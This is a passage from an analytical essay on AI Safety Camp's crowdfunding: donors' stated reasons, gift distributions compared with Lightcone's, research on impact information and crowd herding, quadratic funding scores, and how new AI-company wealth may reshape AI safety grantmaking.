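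The donors who didn't mention having attended relied on what other people said. Jason gave because of the alumni's comments and what Jason called a well-written argument for past impact. Jay Bailey gave $1,000 after noticing that many people who do good work had started at the camp and that it cost far less than MATS, a judgement Bailey called "largely based on vibes and not explicit calculation". Austin Chen had no first-hand view of the camp's quality and mostly deferred to what others had written online. Chen also favours retroactive funding, or paying people for good work they have already done, which would make the camp's past a reason to give even if its next edition is weaker.

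The comments on the 10th-edition page are similar. Isaak Freeman supported the camp "without any in-depth evaluation", and Ravi Parikh and Alexander Mont gave general reasons for bringing more people into AI safety. Chen approved the project for Manifund because the write-up was compelling and a few trusted people vouched for it.

The appeals open with an endorsement from Zvi Mowshowitz, which begins, "By all accounts they are the gold standard for this type of thing." Mowshowitz has seen many applications, having been an SFF recommender three times by the time of *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025). But Mowshowitz is reporting other people's opinions in that sentence, and goes on to say that the camp is where Mowshowitz would start if backing a programme of this kind. A donor who hears the same praise from Mowshowitz, alumni and other donors may be hearing the opinions of the same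 few people each time. No donor who commented cited the endorsement, so it is hard to tell whether it brought in any money.

Jason and Chen were puzzled by the lack of interest from others, and Chen gave it as one reason for not donating much more. Bushnaq gave it little weight, believing that the usual donors had doubted the camp since its first edition and had repeatedly been wrong. Ellen invited people who had decided against donating to explain why, but nobody did on the page. Readers can therefore learn much more from the comments about why people gave than about why others didn't.

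The twelve donors gave only about a fifth of the money raised for the 11th edition, and whoever made the two largest gifts did not publicly explain why.

For the 12th edition, AI Safety Camp dropped the three totals from its appeal. It kept the endorsement and described the track record only in general terms.

### Experiments on impact information

In the best-known field experiment on whether evidence of impact raises donations, the economists Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood worked with Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that combines small loans with training. J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment* describes two mailings, in 2007 and 2008, to a sample of 21,643 people who had given to the charity in the previous three years. Some received a letter with a page about one woman the charity had helped. Others received the same page with a different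 last paragraph, which said that rigorous scientific methods had shown the programme worked.

The scientific paragraph made no difference overall. But people who had previously given $100 or more gave $12.98 (14%) more than the comparison group's average of $92.17. Those who had given less than $100 became 1.4 percentage points less likely to donate, from a base of 27.5%. Karlan and Wood suggest that large donors care more about results, and that analytical language interrupts the emotional response that prompts smaller gifts.

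This explanation is less certain than it once seemed. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that the advantage of describing a single named beneficiary over citing statistics did not hold up in field experiments. Telling people what most others give also had much weaker effects, or none, when retested.

Christine Exley offers another explanation in *Using Charity Performance Metrics as an Excuse Not to Give*. People who would rather keep their money can use a charity's mediocre score as an excuse, even if the score wouldn't bother them when their own money wasn't at stake. In one study, participants made 21 choices between a donation to a charity and money for themselves, with the amount for themselves rising from nothing to $2 in 10-cent steps. The point at which they switched to taking the money showed how much they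 valued the donation. Exley concludes from a series of such experiments that performance metrics may help people give more effectively but may also supply excuses not to give.

Newer trials have found little effect either way. *The Impact of Impact Information on Donor Behavior* brings together several experiments. In one, a large postal appeal by a Swiss charity, figures on impact per unit of cost had at most a small effect. In another, realistic impact information seemed either to have no effect on the number of donors or to reduce it, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out anything from an 80% fall to a 40% rise.

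Impact information may do more to change where people give than how much they give. Nonprofit Quarterly describes an experiment in which participants chose more efficient charities when someone else paid for the impact data, which raised the average impact of their donations by about 13%. The total they gave stayed the same. These participants are closer to a Manifund donor who has already decided to support AI safety and is choosing between projects. Such a donor could use comparable figures for the camp and MATS, but none exist.

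The mailing results apply only loosely to the camp. Freedom from Hunger wrote to past donors who had not asked for a letter and had probably never seen its work in Peru, where the evidence came from. Many of the camp's small donors had spent three months in the programme, and visitors to its page could question the organisers directly. A paragraph of statistics may have put off the charity's small donors, but there is no good reason to expect the same effect on the camp's. The evidence also differed, since Freedom from Hunger had a randomised trial, whereas the camp had a list of alumni and an assessment without a control group.

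AI Safety Camp could show different appeals to different readers and compare the results, but it would learn little. Karlan and Wood needed thousands of people to detect a change of 1.4 percentage points, while the camp's 11th edition received 25 gifts on Manifund.

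## Does the money raised measure community support or popularity?

A fundraising total depends on how many people back a project, how much each of them would give up for it, how well they know it, how many people heard the appeal, and how rich the donors are, and it doesn't separate these factors. Here, a project has community support if many people who know its work would make some sacrifice to keep it going, and it is popular if many people have heard of it and like it.

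The total a project raises doesn't show how many people gave, or what share of the people it reached did. Suppose two projects each raise $10,000, the first from one person who earns $5 million a year and the second from a hundred people who each earn $50,000 and give $100. Every donor has given 0.2% of a year's income, so by that measure they all care equally, but the second project has a hundred times as many backers. If the first project's organisers wrote to 20 people and the second project's appeal reached 100,000, then 5% of the first audience gave, against 0.1% of the second.

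### Who gave to the camp

Ellen's Manifund profile lists the amount of every gift to the three AISC drives, without names. Someone who gave twice appears twice.

| Drive | Gifts | Raised | Mean gift | Median gift | Share from the two largest gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th edition | 35 | $68,463 | $1,956 | $250 | 44% |
| 11th edition | 25 | $45,185 | $1,807 | $100 | 71% |
| 12th edition | 5 | $40,290 | $8,058 | $90 | Over 99% |

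On the page for AI Safety Camp's 10th edition, Austin Chen praised the organisers for drawing donations from many members of the effective altruism community (people who try to work out how to do the most good) instead of from one large funder. The camp did have many donors, but two gifts of $15,000 made up $30,000 of the $48,257 it first withdrew.

For the 11th edition, Ellen's fundraising page shows how much each commenter gave. Removing those gifts from the full list leaves 12 from people who didn't comment. Three of these ($20,000, $12,020 and $4,000) made up 80% of all the money raised, and the other nine totaled $405. The eight commenters who had taken part in the camp gave $6,250, including $5,500 from Bushnaq. Alumni made most of the public case for the camp but gave about one-seventh of the money, unless some of the donors who didn't comment were also alumni.

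About 380 people took part in the first nine editions, so the eight known alumni donors are roughly 2% of them. Even if every donor to the 11th edition had attended, the share would be only about 6%. Alumni who didn't donate may still have valued the camp. Six more past participants praised it on the same page without giving money there, and one of them, Chris Leong, had made a small donation on another site. Many people trying to enter a field have little money to spare, which is why the camp pays stipends.

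Alumni know the camp better than any grantmaker does, and their feedback includes criticism. Leong attended in 2020, returned to lead a project and credited the camp with a better research direction. Leong also wanted the organisers to filter projects more, because newcomers can't be expected to judge which ones are worth pursuing. Linsefors replied that the camp's existing bar for projects already covered this. A funder could learn from that exchange, but it doesn't affect the total raised.

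The alumni who comment also probably view the camp more favourably than alumni in general, because people who got little from it, or left AI safety afterwards, have little reason to visit its fundraising page. Grateful alumni are judging what the camp did for them, which is only part of what a donor who cares about AI risk wants to know.

By the 12th edition there was hardly a crowd left to measure, with at most four people giving besides the donor of $40,000.

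### Who gave to Lightcone

In August 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's Every.org page showed 69 supporters and about $1.46 million raised, an average of about $21,000 each. Every.org names a few of the donors but not the amounts they gave, so the median is unknown, though it is probably much lower. Lightcone raised 32 times as much there as the camp did for its 11th edition, from fewer than three times as many donors, so the gap comes mainly from the size of the gifts. Lightcone also takes gifts by other routes, which could change the comparison somewhat.

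An older Lightcone appeal on Manifund, which raised $82,005, provides more information about individual donors. Twenty donors left comments, and they gave between $10 and $5,000, with a median of $200. Together they gave $16,369, a fifth of the total, which is almost exactly the share that commenters gave to the camp's 11th edition.

Most of the twenty were users saying thank you. Steven Byrnes, a full-time alignment researcher, wrote that getting into the field would have been impossible without LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. Chen valued LessWrong and Lighthaven at about $200 a month, comparing this to the price of a climbing gym, and gave $5,000 to cover the previous two years. Chen had never used the camp and gave it $1,000. The difference between the two gifts has at least as much to do with what Chen had used as with the impact of either organisation.

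Other donors distinguished gratitude from impact. Neel Nanda was unsure whether Lightcone was a good place to give an extra dollar, but he had benefited from its work and gave $50. Michael Dickens found the write-up persuasive but wasn't convinced that Lightcone was the best use of the money. Chin Ze Shen gave $20, partly to show other people that a tiny donation was fine.

A listed donation may not have come from the donor's own money. Chen's Manifund balance included a $50,000 budget for making grants to other people's projects. Oliver Habryka is listed as giving $750 to Lightcone, Habryka's own organisation, and Rafe Kennedy, who answered a donor's question on Lightcone's behalf, is listed as giving $400.

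Lightcone can reach many more people than the camp can. It posts its appeals on the forum it runs, which had almost twice as many visitors in 2025 as in earlier years. It also built the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI that has had more than 9 million views. 69 supporters is a small number for an audience of that size. Lightcone's popularity probably helped it find a few dozen people who could afford large gifts, but the total is weak evidence of what most of its readers think.

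The total raised also leaves out people who considered giving and decided not to. One former donor argued publicly that anyone trying to do the most good should not fund Lightcone. Lightcone's venue, Lighthaven, had hosted an event with Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, and Habryka had said that AI companies could hire it for recruiting, perhaps at a higher price. Some donors had thought they were paying for a place devoted to reducing AI risk, and regretted giving. The former donor also accused Habryka of passing on plans shared in confidence, and thought that running LessWrong should cost far less than Lightcone spends.

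Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum received this piece poorly, and its score fell to minus 8. One commenter found the complaint about confidentiality too vague to follow, but wouldn't donate to Lightcone either, for different reasons. Another thought the argument unpersuasive and also wouldn't donate. The writer and both commenters disagreed about the case, but all three had decided against giving. Someone looking at a fundraising page couldn't tell them apart from people who have never heard of Lightcone.

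### What a crowd can see that evaluators miss

One argument for crowdfunding is that, without it, a small number of people decide which projects get money. In Manifund's *10th edition of AI Safety Camp*, the organisers wrote that they had spent little time networking and explaining their views to funders, and partly blamed their shortage of money on this. If they were right, the funders' refusals partly reflected how well the organisers knew them. A public appeal lets a project also be judged by people with different tastes and, in the case of alumni, far more direct experience of it.

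In *Wisdom or Madness?* (2016), Ethan Mollick and Ramana Nanda compared the public's funding choices with experts' judgments. They asked a panel of national experts to judge theatre projects that had sought money on Kickstarter, a site where the public pays for creative work in advance. They picked theatre because they expected experts and the public to disagree about it, but the two groups agreed to a significant extent. Where they differed, the crowd had usually funded a project that the experts would have turned down. The projects that only the crowd liked turned out no worse than those that both groups liked. Mollick and Nanda concluded that crowdfunding can support good projects that experts wrongly reject.

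That is close to what AI Safety Camp's supporters believe happened in 2024. But people who pay for a play can see it and decide whether they liked it, while donors to the camp mostly won't find out whether it reduced the risk from AI. Alumni are its end users only in the sense that they can tell whether they had a useful three months. The crowd's opinion deserves considerable weight on that narrower question.

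Crowdfunding for science is a closer comparison, since the public can't easily judge research. *Crowdfunding scientific research* (2019), by Henry Sauermann, Chiara Franzoni and Kourosh Shafi, examined more than 700 campaigns on Experiment.com, a crowdfunding site for research. Students and junior researchers were more likely to reach their targets than senior scientists, and women did better than men. Scientists' earlier publications had little relation to their success.

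This last result could mean that donors recognised promise that grant committees overlook by relying on publication records. It could also mean that donors responded to a good video and a large circle of friends, and gave little weight to the quality of the science. Sauermann and colleagues measured which campaigns reached their targets, so their data can't settle which explanation is right. The finding suggests that a programme whose project leads mostly have no track record can still raise money, but it doesn't show whether that money is well spent.

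### What a crowd rewards

Donors also influence each other. In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014), Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues gave money to randomly chosen new projects on Kickstarter. Those projects were more likely to attract further donations than similar projects that received no such gift. Since the choice was random, quality can't explain the difference. Larger initial gifts did little more than small ones, so early support seems to matter, but its effect doesn't keep growing without limit.

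Copying other people can be sensible. In *Rational Herding in Microloan Markets* (2012), Juanjuan Zhang and Peng Liu studied loan requests on Prosper, an American site where individuals lend to one another. Requests that had already raised a lot of money attracted more, but lenders also considered why others had lent. If a borrower attracted money despite a poor credit grade, later lenders seemed to infer that earlier ones knew something good about the borrower. This kind of herding helped to predict which loans would be repaid.

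Both kinds of copying could have affected the camp. Isaak Freeman, whom Ellen thanked for being a first mover, gave to the 10th edition partly as a "signal-boost". A year later, Chen held back because there were no other donors. If Chen and others were all waiting for somebody better informed to give first, a low total might have mostly reflected a slow start. Zhang and Liu's lenders could lose their own money on a bad guess, and would learn within a few years whether the borrower repaid. A donor to AI safety who copies another donor's mistake has no repayment record to reveal it.

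Donors may also misjudge what matters. Valuable work that is dull, technical or unwelcome has trouble attracting many small gifts, and organisers who sound desperate or have a famous friend may raise more than they should. The camp's stop/pause projects complicate this objection, because they put off some donors but two others earmarked $15,000 for them. Crowdfunding doesn't need a majority, so an unpopular project can survive with a few committed backers, especially if they are rich. This helps minority causes, and it's another reason not to treat the total as a vote.

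### Counting people instead of dollars

Quadratic funding is a way of dividing a matching fund that favours projects with many backers. For each project, the organisers of the fund take the square root of every person's gift, add the roots together and square the result:

score = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here each c is one person's gift. A project's claim on the matching fund is its score minus the money it has raised, and the organisers scale all the claims down to fit the fund. A project with a single gift of $10,000 has a score of $10,000, so it gets no match. A project with a hundred gifts of $100 has a score of (100 × 10)², or $1 million, so its claim is $990,000.

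If every gift is counted as coming from a separate person, the formula gives scores of about $1.18 million for the camp's 10th edition, $393,000 for the 11th and $55,000 for the 12th. Dividing each score by the money raised gives the number of equal gifts that would have produced the same result, which is about 17 for the 10th edition, 9 for the 11th and 1.4 for the 12th. The 10th edition raised only 1.7 times as much as the 12th, but its score was about 22 times higher. The scores therefore suggest something closer to a collapse in support for the camp than the gentle decline suggested by the totals.

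In 2024, Manifund ran a $200,000 quadratic funding round called EA Community Choice. It gave each participant between $100 and $800 to donate, and their choices determined how it divided $100,000 in matching funds. Giving people budgets removes most of the advantage of wealth, but well-known projects still have an advantage. The round also asked people to support projects that had helped them personally, which favours a forum that nearly everyone in the community reads. Nanda described the $50 for Lightcone as in the spirit of the round, and Habryka's own $750 may also have come from the round.

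AI Safety Camp doesn't appear to have taken part. Its 10th-edition page was still open for donations that summer, but none of the commenters mentioned the round and Ellen's list of payments has nothing labelled as a match. That is a pity, because a programme with hundreds of grateful alumni, few of them rich, was well placed to benefit. The round would have tested its support better than any of its own fundraisers did, though it would have needed protection against donors splitting one gift among several accounts to increase the match.

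### Paying for judgement

Lightcone launched the Lightcone Commons platform in 2026 to improve funding decisions, not to count supporters. Habryka explains in *Lightcone Commons* that funders and paid evaluators each enter the order in which they would spend money. An evaluator might fund one project until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar for the next project. A funder can rank projects in the same way, or rank evaluators and let them choose the projects.

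When several funders want the same project, the software splits the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would fund a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the rest. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform takes 3%. Funders can read the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit money.

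This partly answers the complaint about a few people's taste. Nobody can veto anyone else's grant, funders can bring their own evaluators, and an evaluator can recommend a project that never applied. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* also lists Manifund as a source of applications. In principle, a camp that Habryka dislikes needs only one other evaluator with funding. But Habryka recruits many of the evaluators, so Habryka's judgement of people still matters even when someone else judges the project.

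The platform is open only to people who give away at least $100,000 a year, which excludes small donors. Habryka asks new funders to join only if they think they are reasonably likely to distribute $50,000 or more in a round. He expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the biggest funders. That round's grants have now been decided, and he plans another round every three months. The camp's basic costs for its 12th edition would have been less than 1% of a $15 million round.

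### When AI companies' staff become the donors

Much more money may be coming. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That estimate covers all causes and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so, and its staff can now begin turning their shares into donations.

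If even a little of this reaches training programmes, one employee of an AI company could fill a $40,000 gap without a public appeal. But somebody would still have to tell that person about the camp. The endorsement at the top of the camp's appeals came from Zvi Mowshowitz's list of nonprofits, which he didn't have time to update this year. His *Giving Tuesday* (2026) instead offers a shorter set of suggestions, with a focus on Lightcone Commons.

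The new money could also disappear quickly. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft cited an estimate of 10% and would, if anything, have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, so a crash could hit old and new funders at once. Another commenter thought this might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled.

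The camp has been through this before, when FTX collapsed. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026), Nathan Young worries that the loose grantmaking of that period is also back. In 2022, chosen individuals gave away other people's money with few checks. Projects that struggled for years to raise $15,000 may find it easy to raise ten times that, and the amount will again depend more on the supply of money than on the projects.

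Small donors would then matter more for their independence than for the sums they give. Stan points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on the value of those companies. For most of the camp's projects, this is an ordinary financial risk. But if the stop/pause projects succeeded, they would probably reduce the value of the shares that fund the donations. Some AI company staff may fund them anyway, but an alumnus who gives $100 and owns no shares has less to lose if the projects succeed.
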